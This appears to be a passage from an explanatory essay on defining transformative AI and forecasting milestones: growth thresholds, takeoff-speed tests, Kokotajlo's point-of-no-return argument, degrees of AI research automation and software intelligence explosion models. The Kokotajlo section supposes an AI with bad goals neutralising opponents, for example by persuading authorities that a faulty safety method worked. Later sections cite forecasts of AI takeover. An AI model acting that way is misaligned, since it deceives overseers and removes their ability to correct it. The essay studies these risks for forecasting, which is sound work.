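- AI systems could do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of the world's wages.
- An AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could itself be the main driver of the transition.

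The condition about jobs is a capability milestone. Its set of jobs is fixed as of 2016, which avoids a problem with OpenAI's charter, where the set of valuable tasks changes as AI takes some of them over. But an AI could meet this condition without transforming anything, for example if governments reserved the jobs for people. Karnofsky accepted that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other.

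### Growth as a yardstick

"Comparable to the industrial revolution" is not precise enough for a forecasting model, so for a 2020 report on AI timelines, Cotra chose a tenfold acceleration in the growth of world output. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Ajeya Cotra on forecasting transformative artificial intelligence*, Cotra explained that growth was about 0.1% a year before the industrial revolution and about 1% after it. The world economy now grows by 2 to 3% a year, so transformative AI would be able to raise growth to 20 or 30% a year.

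Under Cotra's definition, software counts as transformative if it would raise economic growth tenfold when used everywhere it was profitable, whether or not people actually use it that way.

Growth rates are easier to picture as doubling times. If output grows at a constant annual rate g, it doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years.

| Annual growth | Years to double | What the rate corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
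| 0.1% | 693 | Before the industrial revolution, in Cotra's rough figures |
| 1% | 70 | After the industrial revolution, in the same figures |
| 3% | 23 | The world economy in recent years |
| 10% | 7.3 | An optimistic forecast for AI (below) |
| 19% | 4 | The first doubling in Christiano's test (below) |
| 30% | 2.6 | Ten times recent growth |
| 100% | 1 | The second doubling in Christiano's test |

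In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI could raise economic growth to between 5% and 10% (Fortune, 2026). That would be extraordinary for a rich country, but 10% is only half the low end of Cotra's threshold range. Experts disagree on whether growth could get anywhere near that range. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) cites published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade, which range from 0.1% to 30%.

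### Trying the definition on two systems

The word "precipitates" is hard to apply when AI improves quickly. Suppose a company releases a system called Alder in 2030. If AI progress stopped there, Alder would transform the world over ten years. But in 2031 another company releases Birch, which transforms the world within a year.

Historians would credit Birch with the transition because it overtook Alder before Alder could cause one. But Alder had the ability to cause it, and a forecaster who had predicted transformative AI for 2030 would feel entitled to some credit. If a treaty had kept Birch off the market, Alder would have counted as transformative. So whether Alder is transformative depends on a program that did not exist when Alder came out.

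Few people use "transformative AI" to mean any AI that would *eventually* transform the world. Under that looser definition, anyone who thinks the AI of 2026 would rival the industrial revolution after fifty years of diffusion would have to conclude that transformative AI already exists.

Cotra's condition makes Birch irrelevant, because it concerns only what Alder would do if people used it wherever it was profitable. However, profitability depends on wages, electricity prices and the supply of chips. Suppose Alder does work that people do for $30 an hour, but chips are so scarce that running it costs $50 an hour. Two years later, new chip factories open and the cost falls to $10. Alder might now meet the definition, even though its code is the same.

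The condition also makes the milestone hard to check. If firms adopt Alder slowly, the growth rate in the definition never appears in statistics, and forecasters need an economic model to argue that faster adoption would have produced it. A milestone based on measured growth avoids this problem but is reached later, because adoption takes time.

### Christiano's doubling test

Forecasters also use growth to describe how suddenly AI will change the world. They call AI's shift from having little influence to having overwhelming influence "takeoff". In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins.

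A takeoff counts as slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be rapid by ordinary standards, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. The distinction matters because a slow takeoff would give people some years in a visibly abnormal economy before the most powerful AI arrived. Suppose growth runs at 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% in successive years and then reaches 100%. Output multiplies by about 2.6 in the four years before the one-year doubling, so the takeoff is slow. If growth is instead 3%, 3%, 3% and 30% before reaching 100%, output multiplies by only about 1.4 in those four years, and the takeoff is fast.

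Fast takeoffs are rare in history by this kind of test. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, though any figures for that earlier period are largely guesswork. The industrial revolution was too slow to qualify.

Under the test, gradual technical progress can also count as fast. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* models the economy as two parts, one driven by AI and the other by everything else. The AI part can grow quickly for years with little effect on the total because it starts small. The total then rises sharply when the AI part overtakes the rest.

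A reply to the same post gives a numerical example in which AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so total output is AI output plus human output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling starts when the two are equal, because AI output then grows from 1 to 3 and total output from 2 to 4. Four years earlier, AI output was only 1/81, so total output was about 1 or a little less. Total output has therefore doubled over those four years, and the takeoff just counts as slow. If human output grows by 3% a year, the cut-off is AI growth of about 3.2-fold a year. Above that rate, the first one-year doubling starts before a four-year doubling has finished.

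### Kokotajlo's argument against output

Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, argued in 2020 that forecasters should not define their timelines by economic growth at all. The argument has four premises:

1. The date that matters most is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. It could come well before any visible disaster.
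2. Faster growth would be an effect of new AI capabilities and would follow them after a delay. Kokotajlo thought nothing else, such as fusion power or space mining, was likely to speed up the world economy in the following twenty years.
3. A point of no return caused by AI would also follow from new capabilities, after a delay of its own.
4. The two events may need different capabilities, and the two delays may differ in length.

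If these premises are right, there is no general reason to expect growth and the point of no return to arrive together. Anyone who expects this has to show that the capabilities are closely linked and that the delays are similar. Kokotajlo allows that growth could rise first, even years earlier, but thinks the opposite order is more likely. He compares using output to forecast AI to using global temperatures to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn.

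Some of Kokotajlo's routes to an early point of no return depend on which capabilities come first. AI might become good at politics before it can do a large share of ordinary jobs. It might also be too expensive to replace many workers. A system that costs a million dollars a day to run would do little for world growth, but a political faction might pay for it. He adds that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, but none of them could accelerate the world economy.

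AI could also become dangerous before it raises growth, because companies first have to design products, test them, build factories and compete with established firms. An AI with bad goals might only need to neutralise the people trying to stop it, for example by persuading the authorities that a faulty safety method had worked, which plenty of respected people might already be saying. AI progress could also be so fast that a much more dangerous system appears before the previous one has spread far enough to affect growth.

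People could bring about the point of no return too. A company that dismissed the risks could use its AI to win the argument about them, or AI propaganda could damage public debate so badly that societies could no longer deal with the problem. If rival powers kept their best AI secret, the economy would not benefit from it, so growth could not serve as a warning.

Kokotajlo makes a similar complaint about Christiano's test. He argues that people want to know whether smaller failures will come before takeoff as warnings, whether many different AI systems and developers will be involved, and whether the public will be alarmed. In one of his scenarios, a human-level AI costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. It quickly outmaneuvers its opponents but is too expensive to change the economy for some time. Output still doubles in four years before it doubles in one, so Christiano's test classifies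 the takeoff as "slow", even though people had little warning of what mattered.

### Replies to Kokotajlo

An obvious reply is that output, though imperfect like every measure, is at least concrete. Kokotajlo prefers a vague definition of what matters to a precise definition of something else. That preference is reasonable for someone deciding what to worry about, but a vague definition does not help much with scoring forecasts.

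Another objection is that AI can be useful in far more ways than it can be catastrophic, so it should raise growth somewhat before it causes a catastrophe. Kokotajlo replies that raising growth noticeably might require AI to automate about 30% of the tasks people do, and that those tasks could well include enough dangerous ones to cause a point of no return. This reply assumes that dangerous abilities are about as hard to develop as most others. If they are among the hardest, most of the economic gains could arrive before them.

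Christiano expected growth to accelerate first. In a review of his own essay, Kokotajlo reported Christiano's view that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy an AI and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one appeared. Kokotajlo found this helpful but did not change his mind.

Christiano has also questioned the idea of a point of no return, because it depends on what people could have done differently. If nobody was ever going to act, the point passed long ago. But he thinks that with unprecedented political will, people could probably still turn back when the economy was growing by more than 100% a year. This is a serious problem for the first premise, because two forecasters could agree on every future event and still date the point of no return years apart.

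The two also disagreed about history. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans. Kokotajlo argued that it was already too late for others to do much about this, although on his data world output had not yet clearly departed from its ancient trend. In the comments on the essay, Christiano pointed out that the British population was growing by 0.14% a year, which he considered very fast for the time. At that rate, a population would have grown about 4,000-fold between 5000 BC and AD 1000, whereas the usual estimates of growth over that period are nearer 50-fold. Kokotajlo conceded that the example supported his case less than he had thought.

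Open Philanthropy's own note on transformative AI contains a milder version of Kokotajlo's point. Its footnotes suggest that the industrial revolution's eventual impact may have been almost guaranteed by 1810, before most of it had happened.

### The argument in 2026

When Kokotajlo wrote his essay, people sometimes told him that transformative AI had to be more than five years away because AI was not yet raising growth. Six years later, growth still had not jumped. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, down from 3.5% in 2025, and by 3.4% in 2027 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). However, IMF economists thought the AI boom was offsetting some of the damage from high oil prices.

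*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026. (These figures scale recent revenue up to a full year, and the two companies count sales through cloud providers differently.) The August figure was about a thousandth of the world economy. If revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. The paper calls this a very naive extrapolation, but it means that either AI revenue growth slows by then or AI reshapes the economy.

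The same arithmetic shows why growth would be a late signal. Suppose AI revenue starts at a thousandth of world output and triples every year, and all of it counts as new output. It adds 0.2% of today's world output in the first year, 0.6% in the second, 1.8% in the third and 5.4% in the fourth. An economist watching only the growth rate could attribute the first two years' increases to ordinary variation. By the time the effect was unmistakable, AI would be about two years from matching today's entire economy.

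National accounts may miss much of the growth in AI output. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that American spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, and that quality-adjusted AI output grew more than twentyfold a year. Much of that output goes into other firms' products, and statisticians subtract such inputs when calculating GDP. They also adjust cautiously for quality, while the paper estimates that the effective price of using AI falls by 94% a year. The paper acknowledges that better benchmark scores may not translate fully into economic value, so the twentyfold figure could greatly overstate what users gain.

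Kokotajlo agreed in 2020 that the market value of leading AI companies would be a much better guide than world output. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he and his colleagues gave some weight to extrapolating revenue, which would reach $100 trillion a year around the end of 2031 if the trend at the time continued. They preferred to extrapolate capabilities, partly because they did not know how much revenue would correspond to AGI.

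Extrapolating the revenue trend worked well in 2026. The trend implied that Anthropic would end the year at about $100 billion and OpenAI at $60 billion. In the discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters said they found it hard to imagine Anthropic so far ahead of OpenAI with less computing power. But Anthropic had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, and OpenAI was at just over $40 billion in August.

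This evidence partly supports both sides. Large commercial uses of AI came early, as Kokotajlo's critics expected, and were visible in revenue. But world growth had not risen by the time some forecasters, including Christiano, thought the danger was close. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes a November 2026 lecture in which Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he also gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

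Those dates leave little room for a slow takeoff as Christiano defines it. If the IMF's growth forecasts for 2026 and 2027 are right, the world economy would have to grow by about 37% in both 2028 and 2029 to complete a four-year doubling by the end of 2029. Growth could still rise before a takeover without producing such a doubling, but the rise might come only a year or two earlier.

Economic growth would be more useful as a warning if AI develops more slowly. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, whereas the researcher Ege Erdil gives a median of 2040 for full automation. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median leaves more than a decade for the change to show up in the economy first.

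## Degrees of automation in AI research

Forecasters who expect AI to become dangerous before it raises economic growth need an earlier milestone, and many of them use the automation of AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as increasingly integral to research at the leading AI companies, and notes that some observers take this as evidence that full automation is on the way. But "automated" can mean anything from a tool that writes most of the code to a company that would run better without human researchers. Those two stages could be years apart, so a forecast has to specify a degree of automation.

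### What AI researchers do

A research project at an AI company usually starts with an idea, such as a change to the training method that might let a model learn from less data. Somebody decides whether the idea is worth testing and at what scale. The team then writes the code, runs the experiment on the company's chips and interprets the results. Many ideas fail, so the team soon has to choose what to try next.

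The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides AI research into coding, which turns an idea into a working experiment, and research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. Automating coding lets a company run experiments faster, while automating taste makes each experiment more informative. Taste matters because experiments use expensive chips, and even a company with unlimited programmers would have to decide what to run on them.

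AI has advanced faster at coding, partly because software is easier to check. An AI can write tests, try something, see what fails and keep correcting its work. Greenblatt (2026) argues in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) that most research at AI companies lacks such an easy check. It typically needs either a resource-intensive evaluation or good judgement about the idea, the set-up or the results. Building infrastructure and making code run faster are closer to the work AI does best.

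### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra grades automation in a sector by imagining that all the humans leave and estimating how far output would fall. In every major sector so far, it would fall by 100%. Modern farms have tractors and combine harvesters that medieval farms lacked, but if nobody could do farm work, the machines would stand idle and people would starve, just as they would have in medieval times.

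A sector reaches *adequacy* once machines alone can produce something, however slowly. It reaches *parity* when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the humans would. At parity, people may still be better than AI at many important subtasks, and removing them could greatly reduce output.

At *supremacy*, removing the humans would increase output. Chess has already reached this grade. Using computers alone wins the most games per dollar, because a human paired with a computer can draw against another computer only by always playing the move their partner chooses. Cotra also applies the three grades to the production of chips and power, but AI research is likely to reach them earlier.

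In April 2026, Cotra thought AI research had probably not reached adequacy. If giant teams of AI agents replaced all the humans, she expected them to get catastrophically stuck and progress to stop within weeks. But she was not sure, because agents could already run for long periods, instruct other agents and leave notes for one another. She thought tens of thousands of them might advance the field a little over several years, while writing a lot of terrible code. No company would hand its research to AI that could only just manage it, so AI could reach adequacy without anyone noticing.

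### Why the two losses need not add up to 100%

The losses in output from removing humans and from removing machines can add up to more than 100%, because production can depend on both. If losing the humans would reduce output by 70%, losing the machines could still reduce it by more than 30%. In farming, Cotra guesses that giving up machinery would cut yields by well over 90%, and losing the people would cut them by 100%, so the two losses total more than 190%.

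Suppose humans and AI together produce an output of 1, while the AI alone would produce A and the humans alone would produce H. Losing the humans would then reduce output by 1 − A and losing the AI would reduce it by 1 − H, for a total of 2 − A − H. This total is 100% only if A + H = 1, as it would be if the two groups worked separately and their results were added together. It can be much lower if, for example, chips are so scarce that either group alone could use them all on fairly good experiments. Losing either group might then reduce output by only 20%, for a total of 40%.

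Cotra's grades are easy to write in these terms:

- Adequacy: A > 0
- Parity: A > H
- Supremacy: A > 1

Parity depends only on which of A and H is larger, so a company could reach it while both are tiny. If A is 0.06 and H is 0.05, the company could truthfully say that AI now matters more than its researchers, but it would lose 94% of its progress if it fired them.

Parity also depends on which AI tools the humans would lose. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) compares firing all the technical staff at the leading AI company with getting rid of its AI agents. Greenblatt compares firing everyone with going back to the AI of 2020, which makes it clear that the humans would also lose their chatbots and coding assistants.

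### The AI Futures Project's ladder

The AI Futures Project has a more detailed set of milestones, from automated coding to superintelligence. Each has a short description and a more exact test in the group's model, and the two do not always match. The tests apply to an AI placed in the world as it was in December 2025, when the group published the model.

| Milestone | Short description | Test in the model |
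|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replaces a leading AI company's entire coding staff | Using 5% of the company's computing power, AI alone codes as productively as the human coders would without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Makes all the company's human researchers obsolete | Using 1% of the computing power, AI has research taste as good as a human staff who all match the top researcher; it is also an Automated Coder |
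| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Far exceeds the best human researcher | Its lead over the company's top researcher is twice the top researcher's lead over the median one |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | At least equals the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large tech company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
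| Superintelligence | Is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | It could do those jobs with a lead over the best human twice the best human's lead over the median professional |

The AI Futures Project measures "twice the lead" in standard deviations above the median. If a company's top researcher is three standard deviations above its median researcher and skill follows a normal distribution, about one person in 740 is that good. A Superintelligent AI Researcher would then be nine standard deviations above the median, a level about one person in nine billion billion would reach. No such person has ever lived, so nobody could check the milestone by comparing the AI with a human.

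A Superintelligent AI Researcher only has to be good at AI research, while top-expert-dominating AI has to be good at nearly everything, and either could come first. The AI Futures Project calls its conversion from research skill to general ability very rough.

The test for top-expert-dominating AI, automating 95% of remote jobs, looks easier to meet than the description. Most people in those jobs are not the world's top experts, and an AI could automate the jobs by doing them equally well. Greenblatt suspects that the test is weaker than the group intended, and he adds a requirement that the AI beat human experts in every reasonably important field of research that people can do remotely. Planned Obsolescence sets an even higher bar, requiring a system that is better at physics than Einstein and better at statecraft than Kissinger, at comparable speed and cost. In November 2026, Lifland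 and colleagues summarised the milestone as AI that can automate all white-collar work.

### How the coding milestone changed

The Automated Coder replaced a more demanding milestone, the "superhuman coder", which Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) defined in *Timelines Forecast* for the scenario *AI 2027*. To reach it, a company had to be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 AI agents for every human research engineer, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A superhuman coder did not have to choose experiments, though Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that the first one would have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a leading company.

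In December 2025 the AI Futures Project dropped the requirement for such high speed and large numbers, and described the Automated Coder as replacing the whole coding staff. By April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* had redefined it in terms of a choice between losing the engineers and losing the AI, which is Cotra's parity applied only to coding. The earlier description suggests that the engineers have little left to add, but under the later one the company might still very much want to keep them.

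This change was mostly in the wording, because the December test already compared AI coding alone with humans coding alone. But the December test used a company's staff at that time, whereas the newer wording uses its staff when the milestone arrives. A company that had already let most of its engineers go would lose less by dismissing the rest, so a weaker AI could qualify.

An Automated Coder might still be far from making engineers redundant. Kokotajlo's median guess in August 2026, reported by the AI Futures Project, was that AI will be speeding up engineers' coding about 20-fold when the milestone arrives (the group's full model gives a median of 32-fold). If he is right, engineers without AI would produce a twentieth of what they produce with it. By definition, an AI that has only just become an Automated Coder would produce about as much alone as the engineers would. The company would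 therefore lose roughly 95% of its coding output if it either fired the engineers or gave up the AI. The 20-fold figure is a guess, but with any large speedup the company would lose most of its output in either case.

Lifland and colleagues also changed their description of the Superhuman AI Researcher. It is now roughly the point when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the world's best researchers with no AI. This is a strict form of parity, because the AI has to beat a much stronger human team than the company's own, but the company's researchers might still add something to what the AI does. The earlier word "obsolete" had suggested supremacy.

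### Counting tasks and measuring slowdowns

Other forecasters measure the share of research tasks that AI can do. The researcher Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, as the AI Futures Project describes it, splits research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and estimates how much more effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) is needed to go from automating 20% of them to automating 100%. A task share can rise years before adequacy, while the loss from removing the humans is still 100%. Similarly, Anthropic has published a graph of how many of its research tasks fall at each level of automation.

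METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) converts the share of work that AI automates into a speed-up. If AI does a fraction f of the work in negligible time and humans spread themselves over the rest, a project that used to take 100 days takes 100 × (1 − f) days. The speed-up is therefore 1/(1 − f), a relationship known as Amdahl's law. Automating 25% of the work gives a speed-up of 1.33, 50% gives 2 and 99% gives 100. The note put the share at between 25% and 50% in January 2026 and uses 99% as its milestone.

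Even automating 99% of tasks may not amount to adequacy. METR's model makes the deliberately conservative assumptions that no task can substitute for another and that AI never quite reaches 100% automation. Taken literally, the model implies that a company with 99% automation would produce nothing if its humans left, because nobody would do the remaining 1%. A real AI would probably attempt that work and do some of it badly. The company's losses would depend on how badly it did those tasks, which the share of tasks automated doesn't measure.

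Tasks are also hard to count. A list from 2020 would leave out the supervision of AI agents, which barely existed then. Davidson points out that the tasks within a job are hard to separate, because firms organise the work around one person who knows the whole context. An AI that could do a fifth of the tasks in isolation might take over much less than a fifth of the job.

Cotra's January 2026 forecast instead counted AI research as almost fully automated if firing all technical staff at the leading AI company would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25% (A > 0.75 in the notation above). Planned Obsolescence calls the threshold "pretty arbitrary" but describes what such a company would be like. Human researchers would set broad goals that would once have taken several people years, such as finding training methods that need less data. Thousands of AI agents would then run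 dozens of experiments across hundreds of chips without further help.

In April, Cotra placed this test somewhat beyond parity, and by August she thought the two would come at similar times. A company can reach either one without the other. The company with A at 0.06 and H at 0.05 has reached parity but would slow by 94% without its staff. If A were 0.8 and H were 0.85, a company would slow by only 20%, which passes the 25% test, but it would not have reached parity. Once AI is speeding up research several-fold, H would be small, so this second case is unlikely and the 25% test is probably harder to pass in practice. Greenblatt uses a stricter threshold for full automation, a slowdown of about 5%. He gave this perhaps a 26% chance by the end of 2028, against 30% for parity, so he doesn't seem to expect a long wait between them.

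Cotra's test does not specify how long the company has to keep going without its staff. Fired researchers would leave behind a list of good ideas, and the AI might work through it at nearly full speed for a month before stalling. A fair test would have to last until the AI had used up the list.

### One company at three dates

Suppose the human staff of Larkfield, an invented AI company, could always make one unit of research progress a year without AI. With AI, they make 1.67 units a year in January 2027, 5 in January 2029 and 20 in January 2031. The AI alone would make none in 2027, 1.5 in 2029 and 17 in 2031. A team of the world's best researchers without AI would make 2 units a year at any of these dates.

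In 2027, losing Larkfield's engineers would cut coding output by 65%, and losing the AI would cut it by 75%. After 2027, the company depends less on its engineers and more on the AI.

| | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research progress lost without the humans | 100% | 70% | 15% |
| Research progress lost without the AI | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| Share of research tasks AI does as well as the staff | 40% | 80% | 95% |
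| Davidson's starting point (20% of tasks) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated Coder (2026 wording) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adequacy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Parity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (2026 wording) | No | No | Yes |
| Cotra's test (slowdown below 25%) | No | No | Yes |
| Greenblatt's full automation (slowdown of about 5%) | No | No | No |
| METR's milestone (99% of tasks) | No | No | No |
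| Supremacy | No | No | No |

Larkfield has an Automated Coder in 2027, although its research would stop without people. In 2029 its AI is worth more than its staff but less than a team of the world's best researchers, so it reaches parity without having a Superhuman AI Researcher. By 2031 the AI would outperform that team by a wide margin, but Larkfield would still lose 15% of its progress if its staff left.

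Two forecasters could therefore predict every number in the table correctly and still disagree about whether Larkfield had automated its research in 2029, or even in 2031. The figures also don't show whether Larkfield has a Superintelligent AI Researcher, top-expert-dominating AI or superintelligence, because those milestones depend on how the AI's skill compares with people's.

### When AI writes the code and people choose the experiments

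The definitions are hardest to apply to a company where AI writes nearly all the code and people choose every experiment. Whether this company has an Automated Coder depends on what its engineers still contribute, not just on the share of code that AI writes. If the engineers mostly pass on instructions that the researchers could give the AI themselves, the company could lose them without much trouble. But if they catch mistakes that would otherwise make the code unusable within a month, the company might rather keep them and lose the AI, even if the AI writes 99% of the lines.

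It is also unclear whether the company has reached adequacy or parity in research, because the description covers only who chooses the experiments, not whether the AI could choose them well. The AI may choose badly, or it may be able to choose well but the managers don't trust it. In the second case, the company would discover that it had reached parity only if the managers let the AI try.

Greenblatt's trials in early 2026 suggest that poor taste limited AI agents at the time. He set up agents to work almost alone on two large software projects, and they completed what looked like three to twelve months of useful human work. On an AI research task, they made about as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. The agents struggled to find good ideas and to choose which to pursue, and they spent most of their effort on small adjustments. The comparison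 between the software projects and the research task is loose, because the research task involved improving something that people had already optimised heavily.

AI models showed signs of better research taste by August. The AI Futures Project reported preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which the model Opus 5 matched "expert humans" in this skill. But the tasks had answers that researchers could verify, and AI tends to do best on such tasks. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how well AI can choose experiments whose value may take months to become clear.

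If people have to keep choosing the experiments, they limit how much AI can speed up the research. A contribution to the discussion *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* describes a hypothetical in which AI research consists of 200 activities. AI is vastly superhuman at 150 of them, moderately superhuman at 40, and not much help with the other 10. If those 10 make up at least 1% of the work, research can speed up at most 100-fold. According to the same contribution, excellent choices of experiment could partly make up for slow steps elsewhere, but when people have to make those choices, choosing is itself the slow step.

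Forecasters disagree about how much research taste matters. The AI Futures Project treats taste as a separate obstacle and expects it to be the main driver if AI research begins to speed itself up. METR's simpler model does not separate taste from coding, because METR considers early research taste continuous with the planning that coding already involves. Greenblatt thinks much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, and that very fast engineers with mediocre taste could contribute a great deal to it.

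Greenblatt also considers an extreme hypothetical in which AI does easily checked software tasks a trillion times faster and more cheaply than people, but is no better than before at anything else. He thinks AI research would still accelerate massively, perhaps because companies would learn to make progress through huge numbers of small experiments. The 100-fold limit assumes that a company keeps doing the same mix of work, but a company with almost free code would have a strong reason to change that mix.

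## Whether automated AI research would speed itself up

A company that automated its research could run far more AI researchers than it could hire human ones, so its progress would jump at least once. The bolder claim is that this jump would lead to further jumps, because better AI would also be better at AI research. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine smarter than people would "unquestionably" set off an "intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that automation alone would not guarantee one. The difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than AI's ability to find them, or research may run short of something AI can't supply, such as chips.

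If Good was right, reaching this milestone would make later ones arrive sooner, which is the main reason forecasters pay it particular attention. Toner and colleagues also warn that people would understand less of the research as they did less of it, and would have less time to respond to each new system.

### The argument step by step

The best-studied version of the argument assumes that the amount of hardware stays fixed. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what would happen under this constraint if AI could do all the work of AI research. They define a software intelligence explosion as accelerating progress from software alone, where software means everything except the chips, including training methods, data, and the prompts and tools around a model. Such an explosion could be very fast because it wouldn't require new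 factories.

The argument has four premises:

1. AI can replace research labour. Eth and Davidson estimate that in early 2025 the chips needed to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expected the number to reach many millions within a few years.
2. More research labour yields better software. They guess that the first wave of AI researchers could cut the time it takes AI software to double in efficiency from about six months to one or two.
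3. Better software yields more and better research labour. If a model needs half as much computing power to run, the same chips can run twice as many copies. A company can also use the savings to build a more capable model.
4. These gains outrun the growing difficulty of new ideas. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each doubling of efficiency takes more work than the last.

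Counting copies of an AI system can overstate how much research labour they supply. If the first automated researchers needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect efficiency gains to close that gap within months or a few years.

The premise about difficulty is the hardest to judge. Eth and Davidson explain it with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling in efficiency then takes longer than the last, even though the number of researchers keeps doubling.

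If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on. Ideas are still getting harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. In the model, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months, though real progress would hit some limit first.

### The condition for acceleration

Eth and Davidson sum up the contest between labour and difficulty in one number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. Let A be the efficiency of the software and C the cumulative research effort, in units that make

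A = C^r

With fixed hardware and fully automated research, the effort made each month is proportional to A, because twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers. Choosing the unit of time so that dC/dt = A gives

dA/dt = r × C^(r−1) × A

Dividing by A and replacing C with A^(1/r) gives the growth rate of A:

growth rate = r × A^(1−1/r)

If r is greater than 1, the exponent is positive and software improves faster as it gets better. If r is below 1, growth slows, and if r is exactly 1, growth is steady. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r−1) times as long as the last, or about 0.71 times as long for r = 2 and 1.35 times as long for r = 0.7.

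| r | Effort per doubling, compared with the last | Time per doubling, compared with the last | Time for the first five doublings, if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times | 9.9 months |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | 5 months |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 2.8 months |
| 3 | 1.26 times | 0.63 times | 2.4 months |

The difference grows quickly after that. Five doublings improve software 32-fold. The next five would take about two weeks if r is 2, but more than three and a half years if r is 0.7.

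Even with r at 0.7, software progress could produce a roughly 30-fold gain in the first year. Eth and Davidson compare this with the recent pace of AI progress, which they put very roughly at 64-fold a year, including the gains from more and better chips. So once AI could do all AI research, software alone could keep it improving at something like its recent pace for a year, even if the company stopped adding chips. A forecaster who is confident that r is below 1 still has reason to care when AI reaches this milestone.

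The formula treats ten researchers working for a month as equal to one working for ten months. In practice, researchers working in parallel duplicate some work. Eth and Davidson say that allowing for this would bring the fast and slow cases closer to steady growth, though AI researchers might coordinate better than people do.

### What the evidence suggests about r

Researchers can estimate r before AI research is automated by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the human effort behind it has grown. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) does this for recent AI. The computing power needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithmic growth rates (0.92 ÷ 0.86) gives an r of about 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

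Other estimates also fall close to the threshold. Eth and Davidson rely most on Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition, 1.4 (90% interval 0.8 to 2.4). For problems less like modern AI, Epoch AI's central estimates range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Tadepalli also lists Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models, from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

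Most of these figures measure the efficiency of training a model, but the number of automated researchers a company can use depends on the efficiency of running one. The two have improved at similar rates in image recognition, but they may not always.

Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimates by judgement. They think r could be up to twice as high once they count improvements made after a model's main training, and perhaps twice as high again once they count new capabilities as well as lower costs. This raises their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because past software progress might have been slower if computing power had not been growing fast. Each adjustment is big enough to move an estimate from one side of 1 to the other, so the historical estimates are much less conclusive than their precision suggests. Eth and Davidson give a 30% to 60% chance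 of a software intelligence explosion if hardware stayed fixed and people did not prevent it.

### More researchers or better ones

Representing research labour as a single number implies that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible. It would mean that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

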